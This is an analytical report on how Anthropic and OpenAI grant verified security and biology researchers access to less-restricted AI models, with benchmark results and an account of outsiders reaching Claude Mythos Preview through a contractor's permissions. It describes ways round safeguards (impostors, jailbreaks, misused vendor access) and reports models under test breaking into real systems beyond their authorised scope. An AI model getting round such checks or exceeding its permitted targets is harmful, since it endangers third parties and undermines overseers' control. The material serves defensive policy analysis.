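All three tiers include the Mythos models, which most customers could not use directly before October. An applicant who requests a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government.

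Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The last ban catches only attackers who admit malicious intent, and the spies of 2025 claimed theirs was benign.

A rule that bans an action is also weaker than a filter that blocks it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that filters under Red Team Access still block actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. The article describes Specialized Access as having the fewest blocks, while ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) equates that tier with having no safeguards. If ETV Bharat is right, only the model's training, the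 contract and Anthropic's monitoring enforce the bans in Specialized Access. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data for this monitoring, though some members with zero data retention are exempt.

The user limits restrict how many people could abuse an account, but not how much each one does. At its peak, the 2025 campaign made several requests per second with very little human effort, so 25 people with AI agents could do a lot of harm. The limits are more useful against insiders. A firm can add only members of the team named in its application, and if it exceeds the limit in Anthropic's developer console, every workspace loses access until the firm is back within the limit.

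On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so a small company can't give its two security engineers the relaxed filters without also giving them to the sales staff.

### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

Anthropic verifies identity itself or through Persona Identities, an outside firm. An individual applicant shows a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. A customer who reaches Claude through a cloud provider must run a command that proves control of the cloud account.

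For Red Team Access, the proof depends on the applicant:

- **An in-house team** shows that its company has a real security programme, for instance with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. It names the team and its leader, and provides testing certificates, public work or a redacted test report.
- **An established testing firm** needs one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.
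- **A smaller firm** without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Accreditation proves more than a CVE credit, because an accreditation body has assessed the firm, while a credit shows only that the firm reported a flaw. A redacted contract is hard to check because the missing details are the ones a reviewer would want to confirm.

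Applicants only have to attest to many of their internal security measures. For Defense Access, they attest to using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and to replacing their API keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access also adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Under Anthropic's December guide, applicants need only be able to attest to these controls, although Help Net Security wrote in October that they must provide proof.

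Anthropic enforces some of the rules through its software. A workspace in its console stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, which include limits on API keys. But no console setting could show whether a customer has run background checks on its testers.

Attestation still has some value. An honest company will probably read the list and fix what is missing, and a false statement gives Anthropic grounds to remove a member. But attestation would not stop a criminal front, which would attest to anything. It also leaves Anthropic unsure how well an honest member would catch a bad employee.

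The most important thing Anthropic takes on trust is that the target has given permission. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic doesn't check each test. Vetting can establish that a tester is a real firm with real qualifications, but not that the company whose network it scans next month has agreed. The operators of 2025 lied about both their identity and their permission. The CVP would make the lie about identity much harder, though a government intelligence service could probably still manage it.

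An honest tester can also attack the wrong target. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environments connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, the fictional company Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour. Red Team Access removes many of those safeguards, so a member who makes the same mistake depends more on its own limits on outgoing connections, one of the measures it only attests to.

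In October, Anthropic listed further reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Stricter logins from 15 December 2026

A firm can pass every check and still have its credentials stolen, as happened to Microsoft customers targeted by Storm-2139. From 15 December, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake login page. Codes sent by text message don't qualify, because an attacker can trick a victim into entering one on a fake site.

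Members of this tier must also stop using static and long-lived API keys by the same deadline. Until then, they can use keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. Anthropic recommends switching to Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's program proves its identity through a service such as its cloud provider and receives a credential that soon expires. Programmers then have no permanent key to publish by accident, but someone who breaks into the customer's systems could still use them to send requests.

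In Anthropic's console, Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require members to turn off API keys. But members who joined before October keep their existing access to older models under the old security requirements, which may make their accounts easier to steal than those of newer members.

### Separate approval for client work

CVP approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on a member's own code, products and infrastructure. A penetration testing firm mostly works on other companies' systems, so it needs another approval to use the relaxed filters for its main business. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product and aims to decide in about a week. It can remove members who serve customers without this approval.

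In a managed service, the member's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report or corrected code. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. In a constrained product, clients use software that the member built on Claude but can't direct the model. Anthropic was not reviewing these products in October. By December it accepted applications for them under Defense Access, provided the member lets it retain the data. It had not yet opened the programme to products in which clients can prompt the model.

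This rule follows Anthropic's reasoning in August that a finished patch is much less dangerous than a model that takes instructions. It also protects the vetting, because a member that offered its relaxed version of Claude in a public chat window could give access to thousands of people Anthropic hadn't vetted. The rule is weaker against a dishonest managed service, whose staff could run attacks and describe them as client work. Anthropic asks how the service runs and who operates the model, and requires a company officer to sign off, but it doesn't ask for a list of clients.

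### The test on CyScenarioBench

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage hacking operations. The model attempted each of the benchmark's ten challenges five times under each setting.

| Setting | Trials that the filters blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No CVP access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
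| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

The 67.6% figure comes from ETV Bharat. It can't be a success rate over 50 trials, because 33 successes would give 66% and 34 would give 68%. Anthropic probably measured it in a separate set of runs.

ETV Bharat reports that the results gave Anthropic confidence that it could share advanced hacking skills safely with more defenders. The test shows only that the filters distinguish between the tiers roughly as Anthropic intended, and that members with Red Team Access get what seems to be the model's full ability. With only 50 trials, the 68% success rate has an uncertainty range of about 54% to 79%, or wider if success depends heavily on the challenge. But the filters never intervened, so there is little reason to expect a real difference.

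The Red Team result means that the real-time classifiers would not have slowed an impostor on any of these ten challenges. An approved account is about as good as an unfiltered model for this kind of work, so protection depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring.

Defense Access is a better compromise. It cut the success rate from about 68% to 8% on offensive tasks, which fall mostly outside the tier's purpose. An attacker could keep trying, though, and if each attempt had an independent 8% chance, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 81% of the time. But the attempts may not be independent, since the four successes may all have come from one or two easy challenges, and the blocked attempts would give Anthropic repeated warnings.

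No challenge in the test triggered the blocks that remain under Red Team Access, so the test gives no evidence that the filters would stop a member from deploying ransomware. It also doesn't measure how often Defense Access wrongly blocks permitted work such as malware analysis, which Anthropic warns will still happen. Neither Help Net Security nor ETV Bharat mentions any attempt to disguise the requests or split them up, as the 2025 operators did. The test used only Opus 5.5, although every tier also includes the Mythos models. That was a reasonable choice, since Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet in October.

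To test the vetting, which no benchmark of this kind can do, Anthropic would need something like a trial in which people apply with false but plausible companies, to see how many are approved.

### The vulnerabilities found, and the risk

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said the models had saved them months or years of work.

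These large numbers come from Anthropic and its partners, who have an interest in the programme's success. The partner figures rest on 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater. Scaling the reports up to Glasswing's roughly 200 members by June gives about the same result, but this would overstate the impact if partners with more to report were more likely to answer. There is no comparison with what the same teams would have found using older tools.

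Finding a flaw reduces harm only once someone fixes it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian article, reports over 9,300 patches released so far, about 7% of the vulnerabilities found. The real share is probably higher, since more than half of the partners gave no patch figures, often because repairs were still under way. Until the flaws are fixed, a list of them is also valuable to attackers.

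The risk is harder to measure. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. That count includes only the people it caught and almost entirely predates the CVP. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. A Red Team account would be far more useful to people like these than a jailbreak, which Anthropic may close within days.

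The benefits and risks also come from different groups. Anthropic individually chose the partners that found the 129,000 flaws, and they had to meet its security requirements. The new programme invites many more members, including individuals whom Anthropic aims to review in two days. Most of these newcomers will probably get Defense Access, where the filters still stopped 46 of 50 attacks, so the expansion adds less risk than one would expect from the membership numbers alone. Red Team Access is more dangerous because it gives up to 75 people per organisation a nearly unfiltered model. A single firm that used false papers to get this access could do more damage than many dishonest individuals in the lowest tier.

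## OpenAI's trusted access for security and biology

OpenAI began reducing blocks for verified security professionals in February 2026, two months before Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic mainly adjusts the filters around its models for these customers. OpenAI does that too, but it has also trained some versions of its models to refuse less. OpenAI runs a separate, more selective scheme for biology.

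### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warns that the model's trained refusals and the classifiers around it could affect people doing legitimate security work.

Individuals could avoid some of this by verifying their identity. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), they sent a photo of a government ID, which the identity firm Persona processed. OpenAI's existing models then blocked them less often on work that could serve either attack or defence. Researchers who wanted even more permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only programme.

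In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for customers willing to do more to verify that they are defenders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also help analysts look for malware and flaws in compiled software without the source code. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

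Later that month, OpenAI opened the programme to governments. Gold's CNN report, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, said that federal, state and local agencies could get versions with fewer guardrails once OpenAI had verified and approved the agencies. OpenAI also planned to include hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. Confirming that a school district exists is much easier than confirming that it protects its accounts well.

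In May, OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber and demonstrated the company's three levels of access with one published software flaw. When a user asked for a working exploit, the default GPT-5.5 refused or a filter flagged the chat. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to run it against one. The request printed in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes no evidence that the user had permission to attack that server, so at the top level OpenAI was relying on what it already knew about the customer.

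From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals using its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant account protection. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on system was phishing-resistant. On 11 May, OpenAI announced Daybreak, which combined its models, its programming agent Codex and a network of security partners, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. OpenAI later gave its trusted-access tiers the same name.

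### Relaxing a filter and retraining a model

OpenAI can switch a filter outside the model off and back on for one customer, or even one request, without changing the model's weights or trained refusals. To make GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI changed the weights, so that version is more willing to help anyone who can reach it. Red teams did something similar to OpenAI's models through the fine-tuning service, except that OpenAI did it deliberately and tried to loosen only one kind of refusal.

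The best evidence of the difference comes from August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often a model responds to requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its outside filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals security researchers had complained about, completed 57.3%.

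Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself refused nearly all of these requests. Removing them presumably helps much more with everyday defensive work, which the model refuses less often. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, the filters did nearly all the blocking. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show which company's model is more cautious, but they do show that removing the filters can eliminate very little or almost all of the blocking, depending on how often the model itself refuses.

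A customer whose filters are off still has to get past the model's own refusals, perhaps with a jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time in jailbreak tests, so an impostor with the filters off might succeed about two times in five, if those tests covered the model alone, without filters. An impostor using GPT-5.6-Cyber would seldom need a jailbreak.

Retraining can also make a model more skilled. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and combine several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse result to the model sometimes writing shorter reports.

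OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a specified flaw, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical, the highest level in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI also trained this model to stay within the scope that researchers set, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents this as one of the model's main features. Without special instructions, the model left alone a tempting service outside the permitted targets in 99.93% of test runs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so violations fell from about one run in 18 to about one in 1,400. This helps an honest tester whose agent might wander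 onto somebody else's network, but it does less against a dishonest one, who can tell the model that the victim's network is in scope.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

In August, OpenAI split its trusted access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the outside filters on GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders, and Daybreak Red added the specially trained cyber models for testers. OpenAI said it would control access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. It introduced the tiers days after delaying GPT-6 Astra over the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

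When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group. By late November, any Daybreak Red customer with access to Astra could get reduced refusals on it, while most Blue customers could not. The table follows OpenAI's help page as of 30 November. "Standard" means the safeguards that ordinary users face.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
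| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard, unless the customer's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

The exception in the second row was new. On 21 November, OpenAI said that Blue users got Astra with standard safeguards and that it was working on changing this. Nine days later, a Blue user in an organisation with Red approval could get the looser version, so access depends more on the user's employer than on the user's own tier.

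Only businesses can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. When reviewing an application, OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the defensive work it plans to do and the account it will use. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval. At Microsoft, customers can apply for modified filters only if they have an account team or an eligible programme.

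An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The applicant registers two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, and then completes an identity check. Passwords and text-message codes stop working for that account. OpenAI had announced that the security key requirement would start on 1 September, and it gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply or lose access.

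For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs its own approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. API requests must come from approved internet addresses, so someone who finds a leaked key would also have to break into the customer's network to use it. A customer with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for detecting misuse across requests without reading the text. OpenAI grants zero data retention separately, so Daybreak approval alone doesn't give a customer both exemptions.

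After OpenAI approves a company, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. In the Codex app, those employees then have to turn it on themselves. A company can therefore limit the looser model to its security staff, which small companies on Anthropic's Team plan can't do.

In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict permissive models on third-party platforms because it could see less there about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. Four months later, it offered both Daybreak tiers through Amazon Bedrock (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). The models it listed for Bedrock in late November were still GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its concern about limited visibility may have kept the strongest models off that platform, though OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason.

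### What an identity check can establish

A government ID shows that an applicant is a real person and makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under another name, but it doesn't show what the applicant intends. A criminal can pay somebody with a clean record to apply, and a real security engineer can decide to attack a former employer. OpenAI says in the application form that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

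OpenAI's other safeguards vary by tier. In May, the filters for customers with ordinary trusted access still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-6 Cyber has checks to block high-risk assistance and is monitored for actions the user hasn't authorised. OpenAI also reduced its reliance on users' good judgment by urging Daybreak customers to use Codex's auto-review mode. This mode examines actions that need elevated permissions before they run and can stop destructive ones. Organisations can customise the review policy, so it protects honest but careless teams better than it protects the victims of dishonest ones.

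Daybreak customers may not offer the looser models to their own clients or use them in a public product. They may test another company's systems if they have its explicit permission, but an identity check can't confirm that permission any better than Anthropic's vetting can.

### Biology access for selected institutions

OpenAI is much more cautious with biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They apply through their OpenAI account representative, so an independent researcher has no obvious way to apply.

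Before granting access, OpenAI considers how an institution plans to use the model and its biosafety and security controls, which keep dangerous organisms from infecting staff, escaping, or being stolen or misused. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that could help with both medicine and weapons development. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks and monitors for abuse. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model.

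Anthropic's 2025 exemptions, which were useful mainly to customers doing biology, also combined vetting with continued monitoring. OpenAI puts more weight on how the institution handles biological hazards, which a general security review might not cover. Both schemes are for organisations, and neither has a quick identity check like the one that lets individuals into Daybreak Blue.

### Why a laboratory differs from a security tester

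Much of the evidence that a laboratory is legitimate exists before it applies for access. A real laboratory has a building, equipment, trained staff and usually a committee that reviews risky experiments. In many countries, it also needs official permission to keep the most dangerous organisms. All of this would be expensive to fake. A front company posing as a security consultancy is much cheaper to set up, so a reviewer learns less from its paperwork.

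But vetting for biology access also selects the people best able to act on a dangerous answer. Biological instructions are of limited use without materials and practical skill, and an approved laboratory has both. A hacker, by contrast, can use a working exploit immediately from a laptop, with or without a legitimate employer. The main worry in biology therefore becomes an insider, like the vaccine company's technician in the earlier example, and a genuine institution may still employ one.

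Physical controls can make it harder for this person to take a sample out of the building, but they don't reveal what he asked the model. The institution or OpenAI has to monitor his conversations to find that out, so continued monitoring matters more here than another inspection of the laboratory.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in biology. If a Daybreak customer breaks into a company, the company may notice and can fix the flaw and replace its passwords. Nobody can take back a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, and the first outward sign of its misuse could be an outbreak. A slow review by experts is therefore reasonable, especially since fewer people need such answers in biology than in security. Security teams face attacks every day, and waiting weeks for approval could leave them exposed.

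### Wide or narrow access

OpenAI has argued for opening cyber models to as many legitimate defenders as it can verify. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told Gold that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of who gets its tools, and that defence shouldn't be reserved for "the Fortune 50". At the time, Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, and argued that a slower approach would help slow an AI arms race with hackers.

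One argument for wide access is that a small consortium leaves out some defenders. A bank can hire security researchers, but a hospital or a water utility may have nobody to call when a flaw becomes public on a Friday night, a problem that OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) raises. OpenAI also expected in February that other companies would soon offer many models with similar abilities, including open-weight models. If attackers can use those, strict rules at OpenAI mainly slow down defenders. In November, some security researchers complained that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who had removed the safeguards from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

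Supporters of narrow access can answer that a few partners can protect many people. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, and everyone who installed the update benefited without needing access to the model. This works well for popular software but doesn't help a local hospital with a badly configured server, which no outside partner is likely to examine.

A larger programme is also more likely to admit an impostor. If one false application in 200 gets through, a small programme that attracts 20 false applications would have about a 10% chance of admitting at least one impostor. A large one that attracts 600 would have about a 95% chance, and would admit three on average. OpenAI hopes to automate more of its checks, which would make them cheaper and more consistent, but an attacker could then learn what passes by applying repeatedly.

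Whether this matters depends largely on how far the restricted models are ahead of what attackers can get elsewhere. In the spring, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview seemed to achieve little. IDM reports that in UK AI Security Institute tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. However, ordinary GPT-5.5 customers still faced filters and refusals, so they couldn't necessarily use all of that ability.

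By November, the gap between generations looked larger. Using the same testing system, GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that keeping the newest model from attackers for even a few months could matter a good deal. TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA. At roughly $1,300 per exploit, most criminals could not afford a search on this scale but could afford a handful of exploits.

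Both companies have commercial reasons to want more customers, and neither has published how many impostors its checks have stopped or admitted. OpenAI's rules also leave more room for judgment than its talk of objective criteria suggests. For example, it considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours established firms over unknown researchers.

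In practice, the companies' access policies became more similar. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, although its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company believes in broad access. In October, Anthropic let verified individuals use its Mythos models, with filters that still block most attack work. Individuals with Daybreak Blue, by contrast, get looser safeguards on earlier models, standard safeguards on Astra, and no access to the cyber models.

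## Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview. A few members of a private online forum reportedly started using it the same day. They got in with the help of someone who had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, using that person's access rather than a selected organisation's.

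### The model and its intended users

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release generally. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that, in testing, the model also completed a 32-step simulated attack that would typically take human professionals days.

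Anthropic meant the model for its partners in Project Glasswing, which included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. It relied heavily on keeping everyone else out, because it did not yet trust its filters to prevent misuse. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it still needed much stronger safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that to its knowledge no other developer had built them either.

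The outsiders had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to the title of Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026). CISA apparently wasn't on the partner list yet.

### How the group got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the case public on 21 April. Bloomberg relied on documentation and one unnamed person, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The unauthorized users belonged to a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models.

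According to an extract in Slashdot's thread of the same title, the group combined the worker's existing permission with an educated guess about where Anthropic hosted the model. The guess relied partly on information leaked from another company.

The worker had permission to use Anthropic models, and software for evaluating them, through a company they had done contract work for. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. It is unclear whether the contract was still running in April, so the worker may have been misusing either current permission or permission that someone had failed to withdraw after the contract ended.

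The worker also appears to be Bloomberg's source, since Slashdot's extract and later retellings attribute the access to the person Bloomberg interviewed. Most public information about the case therefore comes from the person who has the most to lose from it.

The group had been using the model regularly for two weeks when the article appeared and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, still had access. The date the access ended isn't public.

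### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said much less than the source did. The table combines Anthropic's statements to several news outlets, including those in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

| | The source's account | Anthropic's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Began on 7 April, with regular use since then | It was investigating a report "claiming unauthorized access" |
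| Route | A worker's permission to evaluate Anthropic's models | One of its third-party vendor environments, which it did not name |
| Use | Simple tasks such as building websites, and no hacking requests | No comment reported |
| Other models | The group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models | No comment reported |
| Damage | The group had no wish to cause any | No evidence of effects beyond the vendor's environment or on its own systems |

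Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the access had occurred, although it didn't dispute Bloomberg's account. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day. It is much weaker evidence about the previous two weeks, because a demonstration can't show that nobody asked the model to attack something.

The source asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, and so had reason to play down the group's activity. But harmless tinkering fits a group whose hobby is finding unreleased models, and people running attacks with a stolen tool would be unlikely to show it to a reporter.

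The source said the group avoided hacking requests because it wanted to play with new models and didn't want Anthropic to detect it. The second reason is less reassuring, because people who hold back for fear of being caught may no longer do so once they feel safe. Anthropic could check the source's account against logs of what the group typed, if it kept them, but it doesn't appear to have said whether it did.

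If the source's claim about other unreleased models is true, it matters more than the two weeks with Mythos Preview, because it would mean the weakness wasn't specific to one rushed launch and had probably existed for some time. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* repeats the claim but also relies on Bloomberg's report, so it adds no independent support.

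### What followed

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation, named the vendor, said when it cut off the group, or announced any change to its vendors' access. The company probably didn't leave the access open after Bloomberg's article, and it may have tightened its vendors' permissions without announcing it.

The EU's cybersecurity agency was to be among the organisations getting access when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, according to people who spoke to Insurance Journal (2026). Anthropic said of the new partners, "Each one will need to meet our security requirements before they gain access" (quoted in 9to5Mac, 2026). This requirement applies to partners, but the April access came through a supplier. Anthropic also planned to prioritise safety testers in later expansions, and their work is probably closer to the worker's than a bank's or a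 power company's is.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes at the end of August, but presented them as a response to incidents reported on 30 July and 4 August, in which models under test had acted without authorisation on the live internet. The July report concerned the break-ins described earlier. A supplier's test environment was a weak point there too, but the problem was a model getting out rather than outsiders gaining access to it.

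Anthropic later set login and device rules for its Cyber Verification Program, but it doesn't appear to have linked them to what happened in April. There are other plausible reasons for the rules, such as criminals' theft of credentials from its enterprise customers. The rules would also have only partly addressed the April case. Phishing-resistant login stops a stranger from impersonating a worker, but it does much less when the worker wants to let friends in. Allowing only company-controlled devices to connect might have done more, provided the supplier had to follow that rule and someone checked.

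Another intrusion in October also came through a supplier. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports that intruders exploited business software Anthropic had bought from another company. Anthropic said they reached only a limited area, including sales, human resources and IT systems, and did not get customers' messages, source code or model weights. It closed the access the same day. Suppliers therefore remained a way into Anthropic, but this intrusion involved company records rather than the use of a restricted model.

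### Which layer failed

Raluca Saceanu, head of the security firm SmartTech, called the April case most likely a misuse of access and not a classic hack, according to The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*. This seems right. The case combines two of the routes to harm described in the first section, the insider who abuses an honest organisation's access and the outsider who uses someone else's. It differs from the theft of Azure customers' keys because the worker was willing to share access.

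Anthropic's vetting of its customers may have worked, but it didn't cover everyone who could reach the model. No report connects any Glasswing partner with the group, and a stricter check of Apple or Cisco would have changed nothing. Developers hire outside firms to test models before and around release, and those firms hire their own people. Anthropic may know a great deal about the firm but very little about the person using the model.

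Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report has the same gap, because its variant on trusted users covers only impostors and stolen keys, not a supplier's worker who gives friends access.

The more direct failure was probably in authorisation, the rules for which accounts may use which models. The group had to guess where the model was, which suggests that nobody had given the worker Mythos Preview to evaluate. If so, a permission granted for some models also worked for a much more dangerous one, and Anthropic should have required separate approval for each restricted model. But if the worker's job did include Mythos Preview, the permission was correct and the failure was that other people could use it, so the remedy would be to tie access to one person on one machine. Bloomberg's account fits the first explanation better but doesn't settle the question.

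The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blames reliance on vendor environments, rather than technical controls, to restrict access. This criticism is fair if a working permission and the right location were enough to get in. Vendors can still have their own environments, as long as the model also has its own check on who is using it.

Little is known about the other layers. Evaluators often need a model with its filters off, so the group may have had a version that would answer requests a public Claude model would block. It may equally have had all the filters that Glasswing partners had. The lack of reported harm doesn't show that any filter worked, because according to the source nobody tested one.

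The leaked information that helped the group came from Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to several AI developers. Hackers had reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic had no direct control over LiteLLM, but it could have assumed that whatever Mercor knew about its systems was now public. In *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (2026), Hart notes that the Mercor breach was known before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told him that this kind of failure was "entirely imaginable" and had been routine for the industry for 20 years.

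### Why nobody noticed for two weeks

Anthropic hasn't explained why it didn't detect the group, and may not agree that it failed to. It said it was investigating a report, which suggests but doesn't prove that it learned of the access from Bloomberg.

Olejnik argues that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, and that such a small rollout should have made unauthorised use easier to spot. Hart concludes that the company wasn't monitoring closely enough, which is a reasonable inference, though there are at least two other explanations.

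First, much of the monitoring described in earlier sections looks for harmful content, and the outsiders' requests, such as building simple websites, contained none. The 2025 espionage campaign was easier to detect because it was large, sustained and aimed at real targets, whereas a handful of hobbyists would be a tiny share of the traffic from about 50 large organisations. Second, the requests came through an approved evaluator's access, so they may have looked like that evaluator's work. Evaluators try all sorts of things, and websites wouldn't stand out much. Some of the traffic may also have been visible only to the vendor.

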